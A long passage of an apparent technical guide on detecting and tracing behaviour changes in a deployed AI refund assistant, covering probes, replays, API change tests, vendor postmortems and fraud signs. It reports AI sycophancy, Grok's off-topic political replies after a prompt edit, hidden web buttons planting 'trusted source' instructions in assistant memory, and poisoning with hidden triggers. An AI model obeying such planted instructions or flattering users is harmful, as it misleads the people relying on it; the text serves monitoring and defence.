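The investigator should look at the text that the software sent to the model, because the official copy may differ. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies from its chatbot Grok partly on a line in the system prompt. Willison couldn't find that line in the prompt history that xAI published and updated by hand. Outsiders often have no official copy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind disclosed the system prompts of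 its most advanced systems.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a release caused an alarm. If the retailer's engineers release something every day, every alarm will come within 24 hours of a release. The investigator can use the records to list possible causes, but then has to test them.

### Fixed probes

A fixed probe is an unchanging test input that an operator sends on a schedule to check whether the system itself has changed. The retailer could write 300 refund claims, 100 for each channel, and send the same set to the assistant every night. If the approval rate for these claims rises and stays up, the customers can't be the reason.

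Everything else the assistant receives has to stay fixed too. For example, if a probe asks for a refund on a kettle bought on 1 May and the returns period is 30 days, the assistant should approve the claim in mid-May and refuse it in July. The test software must therefore supply the same date in every run.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Most services choose words partly at random, and some variation remains even without this randomness. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and that the other requests slightly affect the calculation. A busy promotion week could therefore alter a few borderline decisions even if nobody changed the assistant. The retailer should send each probe several times and compare approval rates instead of single answers.

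A dispute over GPT-4 shows how a badly chosen set of probes can mislead. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on four tasks. They found worse results on two of them, writing code and checking whether a number is prime, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* reports that both models did slightly better on visual puzzles. It also notes that the code test checked only whether the code ran, not whether it was correct.

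The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then found that all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) describes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so its score fell sharply. When they used 500 composite numbers, the apparent decline disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded there was no evidence of lost capability, although the model now responded differently to certain prompts and needed slightly different ones to show the same ability.

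They were right that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability, but it can still break software that depends on the old behaviour. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer science professor at Columbia University, describes how developers come to trust a behaviour that then changes without their knowledge, making the whole application misbehave. The retailer's probes therefore need both valid and invalid claims, because with only valid ones, an assistant that had started approving everything would appear to have improved.

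### Replaying old and new requests

Probes are artificial, so the retailer should also rerun real requests. A replay test sends old requests to the current system and new requests to a saved earlier version. If the whole 5-point rise in the partner rate had a single explanation, the two replays could produce four patterns.

| Partner shops (invented case) | New requests on saved system: 40% approved | New requests on saved system: 45% approved |
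|---|---|---|
| **Old requests on current system: 40% approved** | The system changed, but only for requests like the new ones | The requests changed |
| **Old requests on current system: 45% approved** | The system changed for old and new requests alike | Either change was enough by itself |

The top-left pattern is the easiest to misread, because each replay seems to rule out the cause it tests. It could happen if an engineer had told the assistant to be lenient about goods from the summer sale. Old requests don't mention the sale and the saved system has no such instruction, so the extra approvals appear only when the new system handles the new requests. In the bottom-right pattern, either change alone is enough to raise the approval rate to 45%, so reversing only one would not lower it. For example, customers may have started attaching photographs while an engineer told the assistant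 to stop asking for them.

Real results are usually less tidy. Suppose the retailer saved a complete copy of the reference week's system and obtained these approval rates.

| Partner shops (invented case) | Saved system | Current system |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests from the reference week | 40% | 41% |
| 30,000 requests from the promotion week | 44% | 45% |

The change in the system added 1 point and the change in the requests added 4, regardless of which the retailer considers first. The system therefore accounts for 300 of the 1,500 extra approvals in the promotion week, and the requests account for the other 1,200. The logs show the same model version and prompt in both weeks, so the 300 must come from some other change in the system, perhaps in the returns policies that the assistant looks up. The 1,200 could come from ordinary bargain hunters or from fraudsters.

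A replay can detect such a small effect because both systems judge the same requests. Suppose that, of the 10,000 old requests, the current system approves 250 that the saved one refused, and refuses 150 that the saved one approved. The net change is 100 approvals, or 1 point, and its standard error is

√(250 + 150) / 10,000 = 0.2 points.

With two separate samples of 10,000 requests, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, so a 1-point change could easily be due to chance. Many of the 400 reversals may be random, but random reversals should be about equally common in both directions.

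The retailer should also replay each week's requests on that week's own system, as a control. If the promotion week's requests produce 40% approvals on the current system, instead of the 45% that customers got, then something that affected the original decisions is missing from the replay. An engineer may have already reversed a change, or the assistant may have had information that the replay left out.

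### Retrieval, memory and tools

An assistant's decision can depend on much more than the customer's message, so a replay is valid only if the investigator knows which other inputs changed.

If the assistant retrieves documents, the retailer can replay an old request with the documents from that day or with today's. Using the old documents tests the model, prompt and settings, while using today's tests the whole current system. If the approval rate rises only with today's documents, the model is probably not at fault.

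When the retailer replays an old request, the assistant's memory can include events that happened after the original. Suppose a customer got a refund in the reference week and the assistant kept a note of it. In a replay, the assistant might refuse the same claim because the note shows that the retailer has already paid, which would make the current system look stricter than it is. The retailer needs to restore the memory as it was just before the original request.

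Tool responses can also change between the original request and the replay. A courier's tracking page that showed a parcel in transit last week may now show it as delivered. The retailer should save the tools' responses with each request and feed those to the assistant in the replay. It should also disconnect the tool that issues refunds, or the test will refund thousands of customers twice. Sometimes the current system will ask for a lookup that the old one never made, so there will be no saved response. The retailer should count those cases separately, because a change in which records the assistant checks is itself a change in the system.

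### Detecting changes through an API

Many operators can't save an earlier version of the model because they rent it from a provider and reach it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's. Providers often offer fixed version names, but customers can't easily check that the model behind a name stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues have developed two cheap tests to detect whether it has changed.

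Log-probability tracking looks for changes in the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record these log probabilities. Changing a model usually alters all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so even a prompt unrelated to the change can reveal it.

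The log probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method compares averages from two periods. For each token *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the average log probability in the earlier period and *b*ᵢ the average in the later one. With *m* tokens, the test statistic is

S = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

The method uses the ordinary shuffling test to judge whether S is too large to be due to chance. The test works here because the prompt never changes.

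The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. They fine-tuned some versions (gave them extra training) and damaged others by removing weights or adding noise. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Score | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
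| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. Tracking was far better at finding small changes. It could detect the loss of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions could detect a loss only when it reached about 6%. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model very little.

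This requires the provider to return log probabilities, which happened on only 23% of the endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that needs only the text of the reply. The test uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely output. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same token every time, but on a border input it switches between the tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

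The method has three steps:

1. Send many short random prompts three times each, and keep those that produce different replies.
2. Send each border input 50 times to record which tokens the model normally gives.
3. Later, send it a few more times, and suspect a change if any token appears in one set of replies but not in the other.

If *k* tokens are equally likely and the test uses *n*₁ replies in step 2 and *n*₂ in step 3, the chance of a false alarm is at most

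*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂.

For two tied tokens, 50 early replies and three later ones, the false alarm rate is 25%, because three replies in a row will often be identical by chance. With ten later replies, the rate falls to 0.2%. Misses are much rarer. If the changed model always picks one of the two tokens, the test can miss the change only if all 50 early replies were that token. These figures assume exact ties, which real models only approximate.

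The researchers use five border inputs, collect three later replies to each, and average the distance between the old and new token frequencies. On altered versions of nine open models, this method scored 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best other method that also used only text scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88.

The researchers also ran both methods on commercial services.

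| Live monitoring | Log-probability tracking | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 189 | 53 |
| Schedule | Hourly for over four months | Daily for 23 days |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
| Changes that a provider confirmed | 0 | 1 |

Nobody knows the error rates in these live trials, because almost no provider would say what had changed. When the researchers wrote to some of the providers, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. For log-probability tracking, the researchers raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely. This strict rule should produce few false alarms, but it misses most of the small changes the method can detect in the laboratory. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected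 models with published weights, which customers might have expected to be more stable.

The only confirmed change was found in the border-input trial. Together AI recorded in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The trial counted a change only if replies stayed close to the original pattern for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four more, so it would have missed a fault that engineers fixed within hours.

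Neither test identifies the cause of a change or shows that the change matters. One of the 37 suspected changes seems to have only relabelled tokens, leaving the probabilities unaffected. A provider that recognised the test requests could also answer them with the old model. Still, for a few dollars a year, the retailer could learn that a rented model had probably changed, and then run its own refund probes to see whether the model's decisions had changed too.

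### Four cases from the companies' own accounts

Companies rarely publish enough to show how they found such a change, but three have described four cases in some detail. Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers the 2026 problems with its coding tool. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and xAI issued a statement that VentureBeat reproduced in full in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

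| Case | What users saw | Who was affected | What failed to catch it | What settled the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August–September 2025 | Worse answers, stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | At the worst hour, 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, plus smaller groups on other models | Benchmarks and small trial releases | Engineers found three bugs and reversed or fixed each one |
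| Anthropic, March–April 2026 | Forgetful, repetitive and less capable coding help | Users of Claude Code and two related products, but not of the API | Evaluations, code reviews and staff's own use | Engineers traced the bug and removed prompt lines one at a time |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Flattery, and encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | ChatGPT users who got the new GPT-4o | Evaluations and a trial with a small group of users | OpenAI reviewed user feedback and restored the old version |
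| xAI, May 2025 | Remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on other subjects | People who questioned Grok on X | The review process for prompt changes | xAI's internal investigation, with few details published |

These companies chose what to disclose, and nobody outside them can check most of it. The cases may not be typical either. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 public incidents, not all of which involved changes to a model, and counted 53% as failures that monitoring didn't flag. But some of the categories are defined as failures that monitoring doesn't flag, so that figure depends partly on how Bajaj sorted the incidents.

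### Why the tests looked normal

In the first Anthropic case, a routing bug initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. If every probe had the same 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a set of 200 independent probes would have a one in five chance of missing the fault entirely. When the share reached 16%, 20 probes would have had a 97% chance of including at least one that was misrouted. A misrouted probe may still not reveal the fault, and Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

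The routing was also "sticky", so once a request reached a wrong server, follow-up messages probably went there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more than others. An operator who repeats a probe within one conversation could therefore reach the same healthy server every time, so each repeat should start a new session.

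Another of the three bugs was in the software that translates Claude's calculations for Google's TPU chips. It sometimes dropped the most likely token, depending on unrelated factors such as which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, so it is unclear whether that model was ever affected, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

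Records could have helped sooner, because complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the same day a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers increased the misrouting. The company didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed ordinary. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to find failing examples to replay.

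The 2026 caching bug affected only Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a probe that starts a new conversation and asks one question would not detect it. According to Anthropic, two unrelated experiments also hid the bug, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions, and the company took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Users also noticed their usage limits running out faster than expected, which could have been a clue. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, by preventing the software from reusing stored text.

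In April 2026, Anthropic also added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the length of replies, after several weeks of tests had found no harm. When users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing one prompt line at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. The original tests didn't cover whatever the line had damaged. According to Fortune (2026), several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

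OpenAI's tests missed its problem for another reason. None of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy (a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice). Trial users liked the new model, and OpenAI had trained it using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements were good. An operator who uses customer satisfaction as a probe score could make the same mistake, because the refund assistant's customers would give high ratings to a version that approved every request.

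Probes therefore miss changes confined to traffic they don't resemble. The retailer should include long conversations, resumed sessions and several languages in its probes, and send them through the same app, website and partner systems that customers use. Probing Anthropic's API would have revealed nothing wrong in the spring of 2026, because all three changes were in the products built on it. The retailer should keep a fixed core of probes so it can compare results over the years, and add a random sample of recent requests from each cohort, since no one can list every unusual kind of traffic in advance.

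### Who authorised the change

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o and the edit to Grok's prompt could have looked similar to an outsider running probes, because both suddenly changed the replies to the same questions. OpenAI's managers had reviewed and authorised the update, but they didn't announce it in advance because they expected its effects to be subtle, so for users it was a silent system change.

xAI's statement says that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, users who asked about HBO's changes of name or a baseball player's salary got replies about South Africa. An unauthorised edit of this kind counts as manipulation,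 whatever the editor's motive.

The evidence that Grok changed is much stronger than the evidence that the edit was unauthorised. Anyone could see the change, and journalists at CNBC reproduced the behaviour. But outsiders have only xAI's word that the edit was unauthorised. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process, but VentureBeat notes that the company didn't name the person or explain how the edit got through. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many of the replies were deleted, so a replay the next day would probably have found nothing.

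A chatbot's answers about whether it was changed aren't evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any access to its operator's records. Grok's reply to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the "white genocide" claim, and its later reply to another user was that a "rogue employee" had altered its prompt.

An authorised change can cause similar symptoms. When Grok posted Nazi references in July 2025, xAI blamed a faulty update to software that feeds into the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). By xAI's account, the May incident was a breach of its rules and the July one was an engineering failure. Investigators could not have determined the cause of each incident from the offensive text alone.

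To make that distinction, the retailer needs access records that show who changed each component, when, and who approved it. It should also save a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the exact text) of every prompt that a reviewer approves. If the hash of the running prompt matches no approved version, someone changed the prompt without review. If the hash matches but the probes show a change, the investigator has to look at the other components and the model's provider.

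Access records won't reveal every manipulation. An intruder using a stolen password looks like an employee, and a dishonest employee may persuade a busy reviewer to approve a harmful line. The retailer should also decide in advance whether engineers may skip the review in an emergency, or it won't be able to tell whether a hurried edit was authorised. It should store the logs where people who can edit the prompt cannot alter them, because anyone trying to hide an edit would also try to delete the record of it.

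## Looking for signs of deliberate manipulation

According to the replay tests, the requests themselves account for 1,200 of the partner shops' 1,500 extra approvals. The invented retailer now groups the requests by referral code, a short code in a link or on a voucher that shows where a customer came from. Of the 30,000 requests, 2,000 came through one code, and the assistant approved 95% of those 2,000.

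| Partner requests, promotion week (invented case) | Requests | Approvals | Approval rate | Approvals above the old 40% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the code | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% | 1,100 |
| Without the code | 28,000 | 11,600 | 41.4% | 400 |
| All | 30,000 | 13,500 | 45% | 1,500 |

7% of the partner requests produced 73% of the extra approvals. The retailer can't add these 1,100 approvals to the 300 that the replay attributed to the system, because the two calculations divide the same 1,500 extra approvals in different ways. Some of the 300 may be among the code's approvals.

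The partner cohort as a whole looked normal because 45% is well within the range for a promotion. If the retailer had tracked the code as its own cohort from launch, and its approval rate had been 95% from the start, about a dozen requests, or roughly an hour's worth, would have been enough to trigger an alarm at the 0.1% level. The code's approval rate is too high to be a chance result of searching through hundreds of codes, because with 2,000 requests, chance typically moves a 40% rate by only about 1 point.

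None of this shows that anyone cheated. The figures could be exactly the same if a manufacturer recalled a kettle and a partner shop emailed every buyer the code and a paragraph to paste into the claim. Nearly all of those claims would be valid.

### Six signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign (refund examples invented) | How fraud could cause it | How honest customers could cause it |
|---|---|---|
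| Concentration in few sources | A group shares one code | A coupon brings many buyers at once |
| Coordination between accounts | One person runs many accounts | A recall notice reaches everyone on the same day |
| Repeated wording | Claimants copy a story that worked | Claimants paste a template from a shop or an advice site |
| Change that benefits someone | Many refunds go to a few bank cards | An engineer's mistake makes the assistant too generous |
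| Clustering near a decision threshold | Claims stay just under the limit for a check | Many goods cost £49.99 |
| Adaptation after a defence | The same story returns under another code | Customers who were turned away try again |

The signs often share a cause, so counting them is misleading. The kettle recall would produce claims with the same code, on the same day and in the same words. If the kettle cost £49 and the retailer checked claims of £50 or more, every claim would also fall just below the threshold. An investigator who counted the signs would find four and might conclude that the claims were fraudulent.

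A sign is more useful if its innocent explanation predicts something else the retailer can check, preferably in records that claimants can't alter. For example, if the code came from a recall, the retailer's order records should show that nearly all 2,000 claims are for the same model of kettle.

### Crowds and attacks

Website operators had a similar problem long before language models, because a rush of visitors and an attack can both overload a server. Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, compared server logs from both. The flash crowds, or surges of legitimate visits, were on a television show's website during the broadcast and a site with live results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. The attacks they studied were attempts to guess passwords and the Code Red worm, which spread between web servers in 2001.

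The researchers grouped internet addresses by network and checked how many of the networks active during each event had visited the site before.

| Event | Addresses | Networks that had visited before |
|---|---|---|
| Television show, 100 minutes | 34,349 | 42.7% |
| Chilean election, 282 minutes | 18,281 | 82.9% |
| Code Red, four sites | 28 to 192 per site | 0% to 14.3% |

During the flash crowds, requests rose because more people visited, while each visitor sent no more requests than usual. The password guessers were few but very active. One site logged 377,330 unauthorised requests from 16 addresses, an average of about 23,600 each.

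An investigator who looked only for requests concentrated in a few networks would have suspected the television audience and missed the worm. 10% of the networks sent 60% of the requests in one innocent surge and 90% in the other, probably because large networks have many users. The worm's requests came from computers scattered across many networks, while the password attacks came from a handful.

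The retailer could make the same comparisons by checking how many of the accounts that used the code had bought something before, and how many claims each account made. But retailers run promotions partly to attract new customers, and even in the television surge more than half of the networks were new. Fraudsters may also make only one claim per account, since they want refunds and don't need to overload anything.

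This evidence is old and covers only two flash crowds. *Going Viral* (Wendell and Freedman, 2011), which studied thousands of flash crowds, describes earlier published research as a few anecdotal examples. A year later, *Modelling Web-server Flash Events* (Bhatia, Mohay and colleagues, 2012) still warned that operators can mistake a flash crowd for an attack. Traffic has also changed since then. For instance, an honest customer's AI agent may now connect from a data centre that the retailer has never seen.

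### Accounts that act alike

Many accounts doing the same thing at the same time may belong to one fraudster. When Google monitors its employees' accounts, it looks for nearly the opposite sign, which is activity unlike that of colleagues in similar jobs. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to detect staff, or intruders using staff accounts, who open files they have no business reason to see. The system learns which documents and databases people in similar jobs normally use, then scores each access by how unusual it is.

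A filter then discards a high score if enough other people with similar colleagues opened similar things at about the same time. The engineers reason that these people probably share a business purpose, and they assume that taking over several employees' accounts is much harder than taking over one.

That assumption works for a company that knows who its employees are, but it fails for refund claims because one person can open many customer accounts. The retailer can reasonably treat ten accounts with years of separate purchases as ten people. Ten accounts opened on the same morning might all belong to one person, although a popular discount can also bring in ten new customers in one morning.

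Kantchelian and colleagues also explain why a sign has to be very rare among innocent people. If a company logs 10 million events a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 false alerts. In tests that mixed simulated attacks with real activity, they report a false positive rate as low as 0.0003% for single suspicious accesses. The retailer is much smaller, but a sign present in 0.1% of honest claims would still cast suspicion on about 100 customers a week.

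### Planted recommendations

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported a case in which researchers could see both the wording used and who stood to benefit. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different texts with which 31 companies had tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies, in fields such as finance, health and law, had hidden the texts behind buttons that looked helpful, such as one offering to summarise a page. When a reader clicked, the assistant received the request for a summary along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

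Microsoft traced the similar phrases in the texts to freely available tools for adding such buttons to a website, so the companies could have ended up with similar wording without knowing about each other. A shared source doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. Some web designers may have installed a button without reading the text behind it, but according to Microsoft, the tools' makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

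Each text also named the company that would gain. An operator usually has only the outputs, which makes it harder to tell who benefits and why. If an assistant begins to recommend a certain accounting program, someone may have planted the recommendation, or the program may have improved and earned better reviews. In the refund case, every wrongful approval benefits a customer, whether it results from fraud, an unauthorised prompt change or an honest mistake. Benefit is stronger evidence of manipulation when it goes to only a few people. If refunds from 200 unrelated accounts all go to three bank cards, a prompt error is an unlikely explanation.

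Microsoft, which sells security software, counted attempts but didn't measure how much they changed recommendations. It says how effective they were varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The attempts still count as manipulation, because the definition doesn't require success.

Fixed probes would probably miss text planted in one user's stored memories, because a probe normally starts with none. The operator would have to look at stored memories or incoming links. Microsoft recommends searching links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". This search can also return harmless links, so someone has to read the results.

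### Thresholds and responses to a defence

Suppose the assistant asks for a photograph only when a claim is for £50 or more, and 30% of the claims from one group of customers are for £45 to £49.99. The retailer should compare this with what those customers bought. If 30% of their orders were also in that price range, the claims simply reflect what they bought. If only 10% were, orders in that range are leading to claims at three times the group's average rate, which needs an explanation. There may still be an innocent one, such as a £49 kettle that often breaks.

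Changing the threshold is a better test. If the retailer lowers it to £40 and the cluster moves to just below £40, claimants are probably responding to the rule, because the price of a broken kettle hasn't changed. Honest people respond to rules too, for example by returning a coat on the last permitted day, so the test is most informative for a threshold that the retailer has never published.

The response to a new defence can also help distinguish manipulation from drift. Suppose the retailer starts asking for a photograph with every claim that uses the referral code, and the next day similar claims arrive with a different code. An honest customer with a broken kettle might also try another route, but the second claim would be for the same order as the first. A stream of new accounts making similar claims about different orders is stronger evidence of manipulation, though the partner shop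 may have just sent the recall notice to a second group of buyers with a new code.

If claims simply stop, the retailer learns less. Asking for a photograph may have put off fraudsters, but it may also have put off honest customers who couldn't be bothered to take one. The promotion may also have ended that day.

### When the model learns from false claims

If the code's claims are false and the retailer retrains the assistant on its past decisions, it will learn from the 1,900 approvals to approve more claims like them. Training on customer ratings carries a similar risk, because fraudsters can give high ratings to the decisions they want repeated. Deliberately corrupting what a model learns from is called poisoning.

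*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) studies models that learn continuously from new data. It uses the term "adversarial concept drift" for false data that an attacker injects to simulate or obscure a real change, and divides these attacks into two types.

An instance-based attack corrupts scattered examples, for instance by giving them the wrong labels. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, this won't cause a false drift alarm, but it can make a model adapt too little or too much to a real change.

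In a concept-based attack, the false examples agree with each other and form a believable new pattern. The pattern can cause a false alarm that makes the model adapt to the attacker's data, or cancel out the model's adaptation to a real change. Attacks can also waste the time of the people who label data, because unfamiliar examples look worth checking.

No real-world benchmarks existed for such attacks, so the researchers added simulated attacks to 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, with 1 million to 9.6 million records each. In one experiment, they gave randomly chosen wrong labels to 5% to 25% of the examples. In another, they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. They paired each of five standard drift detectors with the same kind of adaptive decision tree, and the detector determined when the tree updated.

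With 5% or 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell but remained acceptable. With more wrong labels, it often approached random guessing. The false patterns reduced accuracy more, and with enough of them, the trees did worse than random guessing whichever standard detector they used.

The researchers also tested their own detector, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data and monitors the trend in its reconstruction errors. To protect against poisoning, it limits the influence of extreme examples during training and switches off inputs that look like noise. It ranked first on all 12 streams in both experiments.

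The size of the new detector's advantage is hard to interpret because the researchers define their measure, Relative Loss of Robustness, as the share of performance lost, yet their tables treat higher values as better. If the figures show the share retained, the new detector averaged 0.82 with wrong labels, compared with 0.66 for the best standard detector. With false patterns, it averaged 0.75, compared with 0.46.

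These experiments test whether a detector can cope with bad data, but don't show that it can recognise intent. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish an attack from noise by the malice behind it, but a careless clerk could produce the same random labelling errors as their simulated attacker. To separate real changes from false ones, they assume that real changes become increasingly common in the stream, while attacks are usually small and may come and go. A bad batch of kettles would also cause a small, temporary change, so a detector relying on this assumption might ignore it.

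### Poisoned samples and unfamiliar ones

Yudin and colleagues, who add noise to samples and measure how much the output changes, also tested their method on simulated poisoning. Their paper is about attacks during retraining, but they trained network intrusion detectors on poisoned data from the start rather than retraining a working system on an attacker's data. They put a hidden trigger in 5% of the harmless examples. Malicious traffic containing the trigger could then pass as harmless. To represent drift, they left one application, such as Gmail, out of the training data and showed it to the detector later.

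In the Gmail test, moderate noise changed the output by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail traffic, and 25% to 75% for familiar harmless traffic. These are averages over 50 samples, so a single sample may be harder to classify. Tools designed for only one of the two problems did worse. An earlier poison detector had an error rate of 32%, which rose to 72% on the Gmail samples. In a test on Android apps, the drift detector CADE failed to separate poisoned apps from unfamiliar ones.

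If an operator finds one answer that an attacker has corrupted, it may be possible to trace it to whoever supplied the data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed a method for systems in which many participants train a shared model. The participants keep their data and send a server only their updates to the model. The server gives each participant a score,

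*s* = −Σ αₜ ∇ℓ(*x*, *y*; *w*ₜ) · *g*ₜ.

Here *x* is the input the model got wrong and *y* is the wrong answer. The loss ℓ measures how far the shared model *w*ₜ is from giving that answer in training round *t*, and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The participant's update is *g*ₜ, and αₜ is the learning rate, which controls how much each round changes the model. The score is high if the participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

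Honest participants can also get high scores. If someone's data contains many genuine examples of the answer *y*, their updates push the model towards *y* in general. The server therefore calculates a second score, using an unrelated input with the same answer.

| Participant | Score on the wrong answer | Score on an unrelated input |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | High | Low |
| Honest, with many examples of that answer | High | High |
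| Honest, with few examples of that answer | Low | Low |

The same comparison would help a retailer that trains its assistant on records from partner shops. A shop that sends many valid breakage claims teaches the assistant to approve breakages in general. If another shop's records raise approvals only for claims that tell one unusual story, the retailer should look at that shop first. Jia and colleagues report accurate tracing on five standard datasets, but their method requires that the server saved updates during training and that someone has already found a corrupted answer.

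### Attacks hidden by natural change

Manipulation is harder to detect when honest data is changing too. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, studied this problem in networks of sensors. Their attacker controls a few sensors and replaces the readings with plausible ones, such as a recording from the day before. Each sensor then looks normal by itself, but its readings no longer fit those of the other sensors. The researchers therefore test whether

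P(*x*ⱼ | all other readings)

has changed for each sensor *j*.

In simulations with 25 sensors, this test detected the attack and identified the right sensor 96% of the time when the sensors were closely related, but only 13% of the time when they were barely related. A method that tested each sensor separately detected almost nothing. Similarly, the retailer should check whether a refund claim fits the order, delivery and payment records, even if the claim looks ordinary by itself.

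The researchers then simulated attacks on three real datasets. Their plain test made no allowance for natural change over time. For a time-aware version, they set the alarm threshold by comparing stretches of clean data, which allowed for ordinary change. They also ran the time-aware test after shuffling the data, which removed the natural change over time but kept the relationships between the sensors.

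| Share of attacks detected | Plain test, real order | Time-aware test, real order | Time-aware test, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy use | 100% | 8.9% | 96.2% |
| Gas sensors | 100% | 2.3% | 100% |
| COVID-19 deaths in ten US states | 100% | 0% | 82.8% |

The plain test raised an alarm every time, with or without an attack, so its perfect scores don't show that it can detect attacks. The time-aware test missed nearly all the attacks because they were smaller than the natural changes it had to allow for. A more flexible neural model detected 63% of the attacks on the energy data, but only 55% of its alarms were real, compared with 50% for a test that always raises an alarm.

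Kulinski and colleagues conclude that telling a harmless shift from an adversarial one is difficult, and in some cases perhaps impossible, without further assumptions. The retailer's prediction interval for promotions has the same weakness. The retailer found the referral code only because it split the requests by a property it hadn't been monitoring.

### Checking the referral code

The retailer can now compare what a recall and an organised fraud would each lead it to expect from the 2,000 claims.

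| Record (invented case) | Expected after a recall | Expected from organised fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the code | A shop sent it to buyers of one product | An individual obtained it through a refer-a-friend scheme |
| Products | Nearly all the same kettle | A mixture, perhaps of goods that are easy to resell |
| Accounts | As old as those of other kettle buyers | Many opened shortly before the claims |
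| Refunds | About as many bank cards as customers | Many accounts sharing a few cards |
| Returned parcels | Broken kettles | Working goods, empty boxes or nothing |

A third possibility is that someone posted the code on a bargain website with a story that the assistant tends to approve, and hundreds of strangers used it. These people would have their own bank cards and ordinary accounts, so a search for a fraud ring would find nothing, but their claims would still be false.

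Until the parcels come back, the retailer can ask a random sample of these customers for photographs. If staff check 60 of the 1,900 approved claims and all are genuine, probably less than about 5% of the 1,900 are false, because if the share were higher, a sample that size would almost always include at least one false claim. If many are false, the retailer will also need to know what the customers had been told, since some may have followed a shop's mistaken advice.

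## Tracing a change to the component that caused it

The hypothetical retailer has now divided the extra approvals separately by traffic mix, replay and referral code, but it can't add the results together. Formal attribution puts the suspected causes into one model and gives each a share of the 7.5-point rise.

### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A simple one for the refund assistant is

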